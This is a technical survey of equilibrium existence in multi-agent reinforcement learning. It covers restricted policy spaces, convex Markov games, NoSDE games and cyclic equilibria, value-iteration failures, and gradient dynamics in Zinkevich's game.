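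The set of policies that are best from every state is therefore convex, and the argument of Lemma 1 gives an equilibrium.

Bowling and Veloso have to switch to this stricter definition of "best" because the set of policies that are best from one given start state may not be convex, even for an unrestricted agent. Suppose an agent starts at a junction of two corridors, each ending in a door, and earns 1 for opening either door. One policy goes left and would open only the left door. Another goes right and would open only the right door. Both earn 1, but their equal average picks a corridor at random and then opens the door only half the time, so it earns 1/2. Under the stricter definition, neither original policy is a best response, because each would do badly if the agent started in the other corridor.

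The paper's example is robots in a building with hallways. Between intersections, each robot follows a fixed routine. When all the robots have reached intersections, they choose their next moves simultaneously, each knowing the others' positions. They can choose any action probabilities in those states, but their probabilities are fixed in all other states, so the restriction is statewise convex.

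Forced exploration also satisfies the condition, because it sets a minimum probability for each action in each state. So do broken actuators, hard-wired behaviour in particular states, and a table with separate bounded softmax outputs for every state. But Bowling and Veloso concede that most techniques for scaling up reinforcement learning do not. State abstraction and state aliasing force an agent to use the same probabilities in several states, and reusing the solution to a subproblem fixes behaviour across a whole region. Policies with few parameters generally fail the condition too. If an agent can set its probabilities independently in each state, either most states have fixed probabilities, as in the hallways, or the number of parameters grows with the number of states, which these policies are meant to avoid.

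### Games in which some agents cannot affect the state

An agent that must act identically in several states can still have convex best-response sets if its actions do not influence which states occur. Bowling and Veloso call a game "no-control" if the transitions are independent of everyone's actions. Each state $s$ then has a fixed weight $d(s)$, which reflects how often it occurs. The value to agent $i$ is proportional to

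$$\sum_s d(s) \sum_a \pi_i(s,a)\,R_i(s,a),$$

where $R_i(s,a)$ is its expected reward given the others' policies. This is linear in the agent's own probabilities, as in a matrix game, so any convex restriction preserves the existence of an equilibrium. The result holds for both discounted and average reward.

The example is a space probe on a fixed trajectory, with each instrument acting as an agent. The instruments can interfere with one another, such as when collecting atmospheric samples blocks the camera or two instruments fail because they draw power at the same time. But no instrument can change where the probe goes, so a restricted equilibrium still exists even if an instrument uses the same probabilities at many points along the route.

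In most of the problems that researchers use to test multi-agent learning, the agents' actions change the state, for example by moving a piece or a robot. Even a repeated matrix game avoids this only if the agents ignore the past. If their policies depend on what everybody did in the last round, the last joint action is part of the state, and the agents control it.

Bowling and Veloso also cover discounted games in which a single agent controls the transitions. These games have a restricted equilibrium if that agent's restriction is statewise convex and every other agent's is convex. The argument for the controlling agent is the same as for statewise convex restrictions. The controlling agent's policy fixes how often each state occurs, so every other agent's value is linear in its own action probabilities.

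One application is competition between a railway and a trucking company. The railway's decisions about where to build track last for years, while the trucking company can change its routes so quickly that its past choices hardly matter. The state is then just the existing track, which only the railway controls. If the railway makes decisions only at certain points, and can choose separately at each one, a restricted equilibrium is guaranteed under any convex restriction on the trucking company.

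In Zinkevich's game too, only the column player controls the transitions, but the theorem does not apply because that player's restriction ties the states together.

### Teams

If all agents receive the same reward, an equilibrium exists under any restrictions that satisfy the basic definition of a restricted policy space. The set of joint policies is compact and the team's value varies continuously over it, so some joint policy maximizes that value. No agent can then gain by changing only its own policy, because any gain would raise the team's value above the maximum. This argument does not require convexity, so it covers agents with separate neural networks and bounded weights, and it holds for both discounted and average reward.

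Bowling and Veloso apply the theorem to a network of message routers. Each router sees only its own queue and the congestion on its outgoing links, and all the routers share a reward based on the total traffic delivered. They assume that any further limitations keep the set of policies convex, although their proof does not need this.

The same argument works for potential games if the potential, the single function that tracks every agent's gains, is continuous. A joint policy that maximises it is a restricted equilibrium. But Barakat, Panageas and Varvitsiotis (2026), in *Convex Markov Games and Beyond*, point out that having a potential is a demanding condition for games with several states. A game can have a potential in each state but none overall. Unless the agents have identical interests, a potential usually requires strong conditions on the transitions, such as independence from the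 agents' actions.

An equilibrium can still be bad for a team. Suppose two robots earn 10 if both lift a table, 1 if both sweep the floor, and 0 if they do different things. Both lifting and both sweeping are equilibria, because the team earns nothing if one robot switches alone. In a third equilibrium, each robot lifts with probability 1/11, and the team earns 10/11 on average, less than if both always swept. The theorem guarantees that the best playable joint policy is an equilibrium, but agents that learn separately may stop at one of the others. A restriction can also make the best playable policy poor. If one robot has a broken arm and cannot lift, the team can earn at most 1.

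The following table shows which common limitations the theorems cover.

| Game | Minimum exploration, or a disabled action | Same behaviour in several states | Separate networks with bounded weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| One state | Equilibrium exists | Does not arise | Only if the playable policies form a convex set |
| Any game, discounted reward | Equilibrium exists | No guarantee | No guarantee |
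| Transitions ignore all actions | Equilibrium exists | Equilibrium exists | Only if the playable policies form a convex set |
| One agent controls transitions, discounted reward | Equilibrium exists | Exists if only the other agents have this limitation | No guarantee |
| All agents share one reward | Equilibrium exists | Equilibrium exists | Equilibrium exists |

### Objectives that are not sums of rewards

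Convex best-response sets are sufficient but not necessary for an equilibrium. For example, Bach or Stravinsky has equilibria even when both players can choose only deterministic policies, which makes their policy spaces non-convex. Two recent proofs also show that equilibria exist in a broad class of games without requiring convex best-response sets.

Gemp, Haupt and colleagues (2025), in *Convex Markov Games*, study agents whose goals need not be sums of rewards. An agent might want to visit as many different states as possible, imitate a human player or keep a dangerous action rare. Such goals depend on the agent's occupancy measure, which gives the discounted share of time that it spends in each state taking each action:

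$$\mu_i(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \Pr(s^t = s,\ a_i^t = a).$$

Ordinary discounted reward is linear in agent $i$'s occupancy measure $\mu_i$. In a convex Markov game, an agent's utility can be any continuous function that is concave in its own occupancy measure. For example, Gemp and colleagues simulate two warehouse robots that earn rewards for delivering packages but are penalized if they move fast in a shared pickup area more than 10% of the time. At the approximate equilibria they found, the robots moved fast 69% of the time without the penalty and 42% with it when both were in the pickup area.

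Best-response sets in these games may not be convex. Suppose that on each trip a robot enters the pickup area with probability $x$ and, if it enters, moves fast with probability $y$. If its only goal is to avoid a penalty for moving fast there on more than 10% of trips, its best responses are all the policies with $xy \le 0.1$. One is to always enter and move fast 10% of the time, and another is to enter on 10% of trips and always move fast. Averaging the two policies' values of $x$ and $y$ gives $x = y = 0.55$, so the robot moves fast in the area on about 30% of trips and incurs the penalty.

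Averaging the occupancy measures instead gives a robot that enters the area on 55% of trips and moves fast there on 10% of all trips, which it can do by moving fast on about 18% of its visits. When the other agents' policies are fixed, the occupancy measures available to an agent satisfy a set of linear equations, so they form a convex set. The best ones also form a convex set because the utility is concave. Converting occupancy measures into policies requires dividing by how often the agent visits each state, so the corresponding set of policies may not be convex.

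**Contractible sets.** Gemp and colleagues' existence proof relies on the fact that bending a convex set in this way leaves it contractible, meaning that one can shrink it continuously to a single point without leaving the set. The robot's set of best responses is contractible because reducing $x$ and $y$ steadily to zero never raises $xy$, so every policy in the set can move continuously to $x = y = 0$ without incurring the penalty. A ring is not contractible because of its hole, and neither are two isolated points.

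Gérard Debreu proved in 1952 that contractible best-response sets guarantee an equilibrium, under mild conditions on the players' strategies and utilities. Every convex set is contractible, so Kakutani's condition is a special case. The earlier rule that assigns 1 to every number below one half and 0 to every number above it has a fixed point only if the set it assigns to one half connects 0 and 1. On a line, the connecting set has to be straight, but in more dimensions it can be curved.

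**Gradient domination.** Barakat and colleagues prove existence without using best-response sets at all. They also allow an agent's utility to depend on the other agents' occupancy measures, as when a team of robots has to spread its visits over an area in a certain pattern. The proof has three steps:

1. Start with any joint policy. Let each agent adjust its policy a little in the direction that most increases its own utility, then move to the nearest valid set of probabilities if the adjustment has produced an invalid one.
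2. This rule gives exactly one new joint policy for each old one, and the result varies continuously. Brouwer's theorem, an older result that Kakutani extended from single points to sets, says that a continuous rule from a closed, bounded, convex region to itself leaves at least one point unchanged. So there is a joint policy at which no agent's gradient leads it to move.
3. Show that no agent can gain from a large change at that policy either. This is the purpose of the gradient domination inequality:

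$$u_i(\pi_i',\pi_{-i}) - u_i(\pi) \;\le\; C \max_{\tilde\pi_i}\, \langle \nabla_{\pi_i} u_i(\pi),\ \tilde\pi_i - \pi_i\rangle.$$

The left side is what agent $i$ would gain by switching to any policy $\pi_i'$. The right side is a constant $C$ times the largest gain predicted by the gradient from any change of policy. If the predicted gain is zero for every agent, no agent can gain by switching, and the joint policy is an equilibrium.

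The inequality holds because a concave function never rises above its tangent. An agent's true gain is therefore at most its gain in an ordinary reinforcement learning problem whose rewards are the slopes of its utility. In such a problem, if a policy is suboptimal, some state has a better action, and shifting even a little probability to that action increases the agent's return.

Every state must have some chance of occurring, because the gradient does not reflect mistakes in states that the agents never reach. The constant $C$ is at most $1/((1-\gamma)\rho_{\min})$, where $\rho_{\min}$ is the smallest probability of starting in any state. With ten equally likely starting states and $\gamma = 0.9$, this bound is 100, so if the gains predicted from the gradient are at most 0.001, no agent can gain more than 0.1. With a million such states, the bound is ten million, and the guarantee has little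 practical use at that precision.

Barakat and colleagues also prove that a single joint policy is an equilibrium from every starting state. Restricted agents may have no such policy, because the best policy an agent can play may depend on where it starts, as it did for the robot that could not tell two corridors apart.

### Why these proofs do not reach neural networks

Both papers let every agent choose any stationary policy, setting its action probabilities separately in each state. Barakat and colleagues leave function approximation, including neural network policies, to future work. Each proof has a step that can fail when an agent's network links its behaviour in different states.

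The argument from contractible sets fails when the available occupancy measures do not form a convex set. If an agent must act identically in several states, the occupancy measures it can produce may form a curved set, on which a concave utility can have widely separated maxima. In Zinkevich's game, the column player's best responses to an even mix are two isolated points, so the set of best responses is not contractible.

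Gradient domination fails in the same game. When both players mix evenly, a small adjustment by either one does not change the payoffs at first order, so Brouwer's theorem could yield this joint policy. But it is not an equilibrium, because the column player would do better by always playing L or always playing R. The column player's gradient is zero because an even mix is its worst choice against a row player who also mixes evenly. DeWeese and Qu's example, in which policy gradient gets stuck at always going left, shows that gradient domination can fail even for a single agent.

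Treating a network's weights as the agent's strategy does not guarantee an equilibrium. If the weights lie in a fixed range and each agent's value is a smooth function of all the weights, Brouwer's theorem guarantees a point at which no agent would change its weights by following its gradient. But an agent's value is generally not concave in its weights, so an agent might still gain from a large change. Learning may also converge to such a point or move away from it, whether or not it is an equilibrium.

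Agents with neural networks may still have an equilibrium, because these results give only sufficient conditions. Team games always have one, and other games may too. The results also leave open whether agents come close to an equilibrium when their networks can represent nearly every policy.

### Players that forget their own actions

Čermák and colleagues give a necessary and sufficient condition for a restricted equilibrium to exist in two-player games with A-loss recall, where players forget only their own past actions. The same game with perfect memory must have an equilibrium that the forgetful players could carry out. The players must also be able to tell whether they have already made a given decision.

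The proof uses the fact that a player with a deterministic plan does not need to remember its own actions, because the plan determines them. So the forgetful player can carry out every deterministic plan that a player with perfect memory could. The payoff from a random strategy is an average of the payoffs from deterministic plans, so strategies form an equilibrium if no player can do better by switching to a deterministic plan. Players therefore have the same opportunities to deviate in both versions of the game. The versions differ only in the random strategies available to the players.

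It is not enough to compute one equilibrium of the game with perfect memory and see whether the forgetful player can use it. Čermák and colleagues give an example in which a player has three actions in each of two positions that it will later be unable to distinguish. With perfect memory, its equilibrium strategies are as follows:

- In one position, it plays the third action half the time and divides the other half between the first two in any proportion.
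- In the other position, it plays any mixture of two options. One option is the first action with probability 2/5 and the second with probability 3/5, and the other is always the third action.

The only behaviour allowed in both positions is to play the three actions with probabilities 1/5, 3/10 and 1/2. A standard algorithm that solves the game with perfect memory would typically return one of the extreme strategies, all of which prescribe different behaviour in the two positions. In another example, all the payoffs are whole numbers, but every equilibrium uses irrational probabilities, including $(5+\sqrt5)/10$, or about 0.72.

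A similar argument applies to restricted policies in discounted stochastic games. When the other agents' stationary policies are fixed, an unrestricted agent always has a deterministic best response. If every agent can play all deterministic stationary policies, the restriction does not reduce what any agent could gain by switching, so the restricted equilibria are exactly the Nash equilibria that the agents can play. In rock-paper-scissors, the only Nash equilibrium is random, so deterministic players have no equilibrium. If the agents use networks that can represent every deterministic policy but not every random one, a restricted equilibrium exists exactly when the networks can represent the policies of at least one Nash equilibrium.

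### Constraints that link the players

In a restricted policy space, the policies available to each agent do not depend on what the others do. In many settings, though, one agent's choices limit another's. Drivers cannot occupy the same space, and companies that share a communication link cannot together exceed its capacity. In a constrained equilibrium, the players' joint strategy satisfies the constraints, and no player can gain by switching to another strategy that is allowed given what the others do.

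Debreu's 1952 paper covered such games, assuming that every player has some allowed strategy whatever the others do. Rosen dropped that assumption in 1965 for constraints that all the players share, but required the allowed joint strategies to form a convex set. *Nash Equilibria in Games with Playerwise Concave Coupling Constraints* (Jordan and Kamgarpour, 2026) makes neither assumption. It requires each player's payoff and each shared constraint function to be concave in that player's own strategy, so each player's allowed strategies form a convex set when the others' strategies are fixed.

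For example, suppose that two players each choose a number between 0 and 1, and the rules require $(x_1 - \frac12)(x_2 - \frac12)$ to lie between 1/111 and 1/11. Both numbers must be above one half or both below it, so the allowed pairs form two separate curved regions. If one player chooses one half, the other has no allowed number. Neither Debreu's theorem nor Rosen's applies, but the new theorem does, because any allowed numbers for one player form a single interval when the other's number is fixed.

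Jordan and Kamgarpour also require that wherever a constraint is binding, each player can move in some direction that relaxes all the binding constraints at once. This excludes cases where a player's options change abruptly. For example, if the only rule were that $(x_1 - \frac12)(x_2 - \frac12)$ cannot be negative, the two regions would be squares touching at a corner. As the first player's number rose past one half, the second player's allowed numbers would jump from the lower half of the range to the upper half.

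The proof shows that each connected piece of the allowed region is contractible by shrinking it along one player's strategy at a time. It then lets the players switch to their best responses in turn and finds a joint strategy that this process leaves unchanged. The players must take turns because two moves that are allowed separately may break a constraint together. For example, suppose the product of two contributions must not exceed 0.15 and both are 0.3. Either player alone can raise its contribution to 0.5, but if both do, the product is 0.25.

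The guarantee requires the players to share the same constraints. In a counterexample from the same paper, two players each choose a number between 0 and 1 and prefer a low one. Player 1's constraint is that player 2's number must be at least one half, and player 2's constraint is that player 1's number must be at least one half. Each player can lower its own number without breaking its own constraint, so whenever both constraints hold, both players want to lower their numbers, and no equilibrium exists. If both players had to respect both constraints, each choosing one half would be an equilibrium.

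If agents share a single network and cannot tell themselves apart, they must all play the same policy, which is an extreme constraint. No agent can then change its policy alone, so every joint policy they can play is trivially a constrained equilibrium, and the concept does not help predict what they will learn.

The theorem covers matrix games, where an agent's payoff is linear in its own probabilities. In a game with many states, an agent's value is generally not concave in its policy, because the agent's action probabilities multiply over successive steps. Jordan and Kamgarpour leave open whether equilibria exist in such games.

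## Value-based learning and equilibria that Q-values cannot express

When agents can play any stationary policy in a discounted game, Fink's theorem guarantees a stationary equilibrium, but a learning algorithm may still be unable to find it. Nash-Q, Correlated-Q and similar methods learn a table of Q-values and derive a policy from it. Zinkevich, Greenwald and Littman (2005), in *Cyclic Equilibria in Markov Games*, proved that in some very small games the table does not contain enough information to recover the equilibrium.

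### Value iteration with a selection rule

Value iteration is the counterpart of Q-learning for a game whose rewards and transition probabilities are known. In a general-sum game it needs an equilibrium-selection rule $f$, which picks one equilibrium of any matrix game. Like Shapley's method for zero-sum games, it starts with a guess $V_i(s)$ at the value of each state to each agent and repeats three steps:

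1. For every agent, state and joint action, compute $Q_i(s,a) = R_i(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s,a,s')\,V_i(s')$.
2. In each state, treat these Q-values as the payoffs of a matrix game and let $f$ pick an equilibrium $\pi(s)$ of it.
3. Set $V_i(s) = \sum_a \pi(s,a)\,Q_i(s,a)$.

The utilitarian rule, for example, picks the correlated equilibrium with the highest total payoff, and the egalitarian rule picks the one that is best for the worst-off agent. If the values stop changing, the current policy is a stationary equilibrium. If no value changes by more than $\varepsilon$ in the last round, no agent can gain more than $\varepsilon\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ by deviating, a bound of $3\varepsilon$ when the discount factor $\gamma$ is 3/4.

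Zinkevich and colleagues study turn-taking games, in which only one player has a choice in each state. In every equilibrium of a state's matrix game, that player takes an action with its own highest Q-value, so all the selection rules agree unless two actions tie for highest.

### The keep-or-send game

The example has two states, two players and a discount factor of 3/4. Player 1 acts in state 1 and player 2 acts in state 2. The acting player can keep the game in the current state or send it to the other state.

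| State and mover | Action | Reward to player 1 | Reward to player 2 | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, player 1 | Keep | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, player 1 | Send | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| 2, player 2 | Keep | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 2, player 2 | Send | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A player that keeps forever earns 1 a step, which is worth 4 in total. Each player would like the other to hold the game, because player 1 earns 3 whenever player 2 keeps, and player 2 earns 3 whenever player 1 sends. The best responses to deterministic policies run in a circle:

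- If player 1 always sends, player 2 should send too. From state 2, sending every time is worth 36/7, or about 5.1, compared with 4 for keeping.
- If player 2 always sends, player 1 should keep, which is worth 4. Sending would earn it nothing, ever.
- If player 1 always keeps, player 2 should keep, for 4 instead of 0.
- If player 2 always keeps, player 1 should send. It then collects 3 a step from the next step on, which is worth 9 instead of 4.

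The last answer leads back to the start of the list, so no deterministic stationary policy is an equilibrium. Zinkevich and colleagues call games like this NoSDE games (pronounced "nasty"), for "no stationary deterministic equilibrium". Formally, a NoSDE game has two players who take turns, two states, at most two actions for each player in each state, and deterministic transitions. Zinkevich and colleagues prove that every such game has exactly one stationary equilibrium, and that it is random.

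To find it here, suppose both players randomise. Player 1 must then be indifferent between its actions in state 1. Keeping forever is worth 4 to player 1, so sending must also be worth 4. State 2 must therefore be worth $4/\gamma = 16/3$ to player 1. If player 2 sends with probability $q$, state 2 is worth $7 - 4q$ to player 1, so $q = 5/12$. By the same argument, state 1 must be worth 16/3 to player 2. If player 1 sends with probability $p$, state 1 is worth $4 + 2p$ to player 2, so $p = 2/3$.

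Here the players never move at the same time and both always know the state, so neither has to guess anything. Each player randomises only to keep the other indifferent, whereas a rock-paper-scissors player randomises so that the opponent cannot guess its move.

### Two games with the same Q-values

At this equilibrium, player 1's Q-values in state 1 are 4 for keeping and 4 for sending. They must be equal, because otherwise player 1 would not randomise. Every probability of sending is therefore equally good for player 1, so its Q-values do not determine the equilibrium probability of 2/3. Player 2's Q-values in state 1, which are 4 if player 1 keeps and 6 if it sends, do not determine it either.

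Suppose player 2 now gets 1/2 instead of 0 when player 1 keeps, and also when player 2 sends. The best responses form the same cycle as before, so the altered game is also a NoSDE game. In its only stationary equilibrium, player 2 still sends with probability 5/12, but player 1 sends with probability 1/3. State 1 is now worth 14/3 to player 2 instead of 16/3. This lower value exactly cancels the higher rewards, so all eight Q-values are the same as in the original game.

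Any procedure that uses only the Q-values must return the same policy for both games, so it is wrong in at least one. For example, if player 1 sends with probability 2/3 in the altered game, player 2 does best to always send, which is worth 16/3 from state 2, compared with 4 for always keeping. Setting the two altered rewards to any number $r$ between −1/2 and 1 also leaves the Q-values unchanged, but the equilibrium probability of sending becomes $2(1-r)/3$. Zinkevich and colleagues proved that every NoSDE game has a counterpart with the same equilibrium Q-values and a different equilibrium policy.

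The problem does not arise for a single agent or in a zero-sum game, where a state's Q-values determine its value. If two actions are equally good for the player who moves, they are also equally good for its opponent, so the values do not depend on which one the player chooses. In a general-sum game, that choice can greatly change the other player's value.

An algorithm could avoid the theorem by also storing the state values. In the original game, the state value 16/3 lies two thirds of the way from 4 to 6, which gives player 1's probability directly, and in the altered game 14/3 lies one third of the way. Zinkevich and colleagues mention this possibility but knew of no algorithm that used it. Value iteration does produce equilibria in general-sum games with several states if the agents' policies can depend on the time step. Garrido-Merchán therefore goes too far in concluding, from the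 theorem and the hardness of computing stationary coarse correlated equilibria, that dynamic programming has no counterpart in these games.

### Cyclic equilibria

Value iteration on the original game, starting from values of 0, does not converge. Both players keep in round 1. Player 1 switches to sending in round 2, player 2 does the same in round 3, and player 1 goes back to keeping in round 4. From round 5 on, the policies repeat every five rounds. No ties occur, so every selection rule gives the same sequence. An analyst who stopped after 1,000 rounds and took the last policy would conclude that both players should always keep, although player 1 could then raise its value from 4 to 9 by sending.

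Littman's Friend-or-Foe values do converge in this game, but the resulting policies are not equilibria. Both players send if they treat each other as friends and keep if they treat each other as foes, and in either case player 1 would rather switch to the other action.

The full sequence of policies is more useful than the last policy alone. Each round of value iteration adds one more step at the beginning of play, so the policies from $T$ rounds, played in reverse order, are an equilibrium of the game cut off after $T$ steps. With a discount factor of 3/4, whatever happens after step 50 is worth less than 0.00001 in this game. Two players who follow the last 50 policies in reverse are therefore very close to an equilibrium of the endless game, but they have to know which step they are on. Policies like these, which depend on both the state and the step number, are called nonstationary Markov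 policies.

If the sequence repeats, the players need only a short list. A cyclic policy is a list of stationary policies $\pi_1, \dots, \pi_k$ that the agents play in order, starting again after the last. Each stage $j$ of the cycle has its own values:

$$V_i^{j}(s) = \sum_a \pi_j(s,a)\,Q_i^{j}(s,a), \qquad Q_i^{j}(s,a) = R_i(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s,a,s')\,V_i^{j+1}(s'),$$

where stage $k+1$ means stage 1. The policy is a cyclic equilibrium if no agent can gain by deviating at any stage. In the correlated version, a referee with a clock tells each agent its action. The cycle is rigid, with no reaction to what anyone has done, unlike a strategy such as tit-for-tat. A stationary equilibrium is a cyclic equilibrium of length one.

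In the keep-or-send game, value iteration leads to this cyclic equilibrium of length five:

| Stage | Player 1 | Player 2 | Value to player 1 in state 1 | Value to player 2 in state 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Keeps | Sends | 6.12 | 4.66 |
| 2 | Sends | Sends | 6.82 | 4.71 |
| 3 | Sends | Keeps | 6.10 | 4.28 |
| 4 | Keeps | Keeps | 5.19 | 4.37 |
| 5 | Keeps | Keeps | 5.59 | 4.49 |

Nobody randomises, and both players do better in their own states than the 4 they get at the stationary equilibrium.

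Zinkevich and colleagues prove that value iteration with the utilitarian rule finds a cyclic equilibrium in every NoSDE game after finitely many rounds. They also show that if the values $k$ rounds apart differ by at most $\varepsilon$, the last $k$ policies form a cyclic correlated equilibrium up to an error of $\varepsilon\gamma/(1-\gamma^k)$. Because the values stay within fixed bounds, two rounds in any game must eventually have values within $\varepsilon$ of each other. The open questions are how many rounds that takes and how long the cycle is.

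Cycles can be very long. In slides with the same title as the paper, Greenwald, Littman and Zinkevich (2006) describe a game in which players A and B take turns to quit or pass. If A quits, A gets 1 and B gets −2; if B quits, A gets 2 and B gets −1. A does best if B quits, while B does best if nobody ever quits but would rather quit than have A quit. When the discount factor is above 1/2, the game has no deterministic stationary equilibrium. It has a deterministic cyclic equilibrium with 4 stages at a discount factor of 2/3, 8 at 0.9, and 693,149 at 0.999999. Both players pass in nearly all stages of the longest of these cycles, because A will wait for a payoff of 2 until discounting has halved it.

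### How often value iteration fails

NoSDE games are built to be difficult, so Zinkevich and colleagues also tested random games. Each reward was a whole number from 0 to 99, every joint action led to a randomly chosen next state, and the discount factor was 0.75. They ran value iteration for 1,000 rounds and counted a run as converging to a stationary policy if no value changed by more than 0.0001 in the last round. They counted it as converging to a cycle if every value returned to within 0.0001 of where it had been one full cycle earlier, for cycles of at most 100 rounds.

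The first batch consisted of turn-taking games with 2 to 5 states and 2 to 10 actions, with 1,000 games for each combination. Of the games in which value iteration did not converge to a stationary policy, 48% had no deterministic stationary equilibrium. Such games made up as much as 5% of a set, which suggests that value iteration failed on about a tenth of the games in the worst sets. In the other 52%, a deterministic equilibrium existed but value iteration did not find it, so it can fail even when the players don't have to randomise. Value iteration reached a cycle of length 100 or less in 99.99% of the 36,000 games, or all but about four.

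In the second batch, both players moved at once, with two or three actions each. Zinkevich and colleagues tried eight selection rules, including Friend and Foe, and found that the rules converged to a stationary equilibrium in a smaller share of games as the number of states grew. They attribute this to larger games having more places where a cycle can start. With 10 states and 3 actions, no rule converged to a stationary equilibrium in 26% of the games, while the utilitarian rule reached a cyclic equilibrium about 99% of the time. With only 100 games per setting, the 26% could be off by several points, but the trend with size is clear.

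Random rewards lack the structure of real problems, and it is hard to know how often cycles occur in practice. Zinkevich and colleagues point to one natural case, Gerald Tesauro and Jeffrey Kephart's 1999 study of Q-learning programs that set prices.

### A game whose only equilibria are cyclic

The keep-or-send game still has a stationary equilibrium, one in which the players' strategies do not depend on time. Under average reward, a game may have none. *Cyclic Markov equilibria in stochastic games* (Flesch, Thuijsman and Vrieze, 1997) presents a three-player game whose only equilibria are cyclic. It does not have even approximate stationary equilibria, although comparable two-player games do.

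At each step, every player either continues or quits, and everyone earns 0 until somebody quits. If one player quits alone, then from then on it earns 1 per step, the next player in the order 1, 2, 3, 1 earns 3, and the remaining player earns 0. If only player 1 ever quits, player 3 earns 0 and would rather quit itself. Likewise, player 2 would rather quit if only player 3 ever quits, and player 1 would rather quit if only player 2 ever quits.

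In a cyclic equilibrium the players take turns, and each quits with probability 1/2 on its turn. Player 1 gets 1 if it quits. If it continues, player 2 quits with probability 1/2, which leaves player 1 with 0. Otherwise player 3 either quits, which gives player 1 a payoff of 3, or continues, which returns play to player 1's turn, worth 1. These two outcomes are equally likely and average 2, so continuing is worth 1/2 × 2 = 1, and player 1 is indifferent between quitting and continuing. The payoffs when several players quit together are low enough that nobody gains by quitting out of turn.

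Fink's theorem does not apply to the three-player game because the game has no discounting. With any discount factor below 1, it would have a stationary equilibrium. The game is an absorbing game, meaning that only one state is not final. Solan and Vieille note that Solan proved in 1999 that three-player absorbing games always have an equilibrium under average reward. However, agents whose policies depend only on the state cannot play an equilibrium that requires taking turns.

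### Changing the target

Some recent work keeps stationary policies and Q-values but aims for a different kind of equilibrium. Jeong and Lee (2026), in *Finite-Time Analysis of Q-Value Iteration for General-Sum Stackelberg Games*, let one player lead in every state and the other respond after seeing its action. The leader's choice can still make value iteration cycle. They prove that after $k$ rounds the leader's Q-values are within

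$$\frac{6}{1-\gamma}\,\gamma^k + \frac{3\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

of their equilibrium values, where $\varepsilon$ is the most that either player could lose if the other chose a different action. The second term does not shrink with more rounds. For rewards between −1 and 1 and a discount factor of 3/4, any two Q-values differ by at most 8, so the bound is informative only if $\varepsilon$ is below 2/3. That limits it to games close to having a saddle point, the kind of game for which Nash-Q already had a guarantee.

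Zhang and Mazumdar (2025), in *Convergent Q-Learning for Infinite-Horizon General-Sum Markov Games through Behavioral Economics*, model agents that dislike risk and make imperfect choices. Each agent is penalized for concentrating on one action, so its action probabilities vary smoothly with its Q-values. Small differences between Q-values can then determine the mix of actions, which tied Q-values leave undetermined when there is no penalty. For example, with a common entropy-based penalty weighted by 0.1, and ignoring risk aversion, an agent sends twice as often as it keeps when the Q-value of sending is about 0.07 higher.

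They prove that every two-player matrix game has exactly one equilibrium of this kind, under conditions on the penalties that do not depend on the payoffs. They extend this to a theorem that Q-learning converges in all discounted two-player games if the discount factor is small enough. However, the theorem requires the penalty for risk to be a distance between policies that is strongly convex and satisfies the triangle inequality, and no distance has both properties. Strong convexity would put the midpoint of two policies less than half the full distance from each, so going through the midpoint would be shorter than going directly. The result for matrix games does not need this assumption, but the convergence theorem needs a different proof or different conditions.

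### No-regret learning in the keep-or-send game

The impossibility theorem applies to rules that use only a single table of Q-values. It does not cover algorithms whose policies depend on the whole history of their Q-values. *Combining No-regret and Q-learning* (Kash, Sullins and Hofmann, 2020) tests several of these on the keep-or-send game. Its method, local no-regret learning, runs a separate no-regret algorithm in every state. In each round, that algorithm updates the policy using the current Q-values as the actions' rewards. The method then recomputes the Q-values from the policy's average value in the next state, where value iteration would use an equilibrium. Each player can see the other's current policy during training.

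They compared six no-regret algorithms. With all six, player 1's average probability of sending converged, and the average Q-values approached the equilibrium Q-values. But the average probability approached its equilibrium value of 2/3 with only two of the algorithms. The other four ended up with correct Q-values and a wrong policy, as expected from the theorem, and their current policies kept cycling.

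One of the two algorithms that succeeded, optimistic multiplicative weights, gives each action a weight that grows exponentially with its past rewards and counts the latest reward more than once. Counting it twice is enough in theory for simpler games but did not lead to convergence here. The conference paper reports convergence with three or more counts, while the full version by Kash and colleagues gives four as the minimum. The other, regret matching++, is a new algorithm that chooses each action in proportion to the sum of its positive regrets, ignoring rounds in which its regret was negative. With both algorithms, the current and average policies converged.

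Both also converged in 100 runs each when the players updated only the states they visited and chose a random action 10% of the time. On Littman's soccer game, which is zero-sum, all six algorithms came close to the equilibrium payoffs on average. Kash and colleagues prove convergence for single-agent problems and some extensions, including matrix games, but not for games with several players and several states. Their evidence on NoSDE games comes from one game.

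## What best-response learners do without an equilibrium

Best-response learners move towards whatever does well against the other agents, so they can run whether or not an equilibrium exists. Without one, they either keep changing or get stuck at a joint policy where some agent would gain by changing its own policy. When an equilibrium does exist, they may reach it, but small improvements can also lead them away from it, even if they start very close to it.

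### Gradient play in Zinkevich's game

Zinkevich's three-state game has no restricted equilibrium when each player must use the same action probabilities in every state. The row player plays U with probability $p$, the column player plays L with probability $q$, and the row player wins $u = 1 - p + 2pq - q^2$ from the column player each round.

Under policy gradient, each player moves its own probability in the direction that helps it, at a speed equal to the slope of its payoff:

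$$\frac{dp}{dt} = 2q - 1, \qquad \frac{dq}{dt} = 2(q - p).$$

A player at 0 or 1 stays there as long as its slope would move it outside that range. With a step size of 0.01, one unit of time is 100 updates.

Both speeds are zero at $p = q = 1/2$, but this point is not an equilibrium because an even mix is the column player's worst reply to $p = 1/2$. It concedes 3/4, while always playing L or always playing R would concede 1/2.

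Even a tiny disturbance sends the players away from the centre, where $p = q = 1/2$. If $x = p - 1/2$ and $y = q - 1/2$, then $dx/dt = 2y$ and $dy/dt = 2y - 2x$. The eigenvalues of this system are $1 \pm i\sqrt3$. The real part is positive and the imaginary part is nonzero, so the players spiral outward. Each loop takes about 3.6 units of time and multiplies their distance from the centre by about 38. Players who start 0.001 from the centre are about 0.04 away after one loop and hit an edge during the next.

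If the column player reaches $q = 0$, where it always plays R, the row player does best with D, so $p$ falls steadily to 0. Learning stops at $(0,0)$ because $p$ cannot fall any further and the column player's speed, $2(q-p)$, is zero. The row player then earns 1 every round. The column player could cut that to 0 by always playing L, but its gradient is zero because small moves towards L barely help. Against $p = 0$ it loses $1 - q^2$, so playing L one time in a hundred reduces its loss by only 0.0001. The corner $(1,1)$ is a mirror image, and every path that does not start at the centre ends in one of these two corners.

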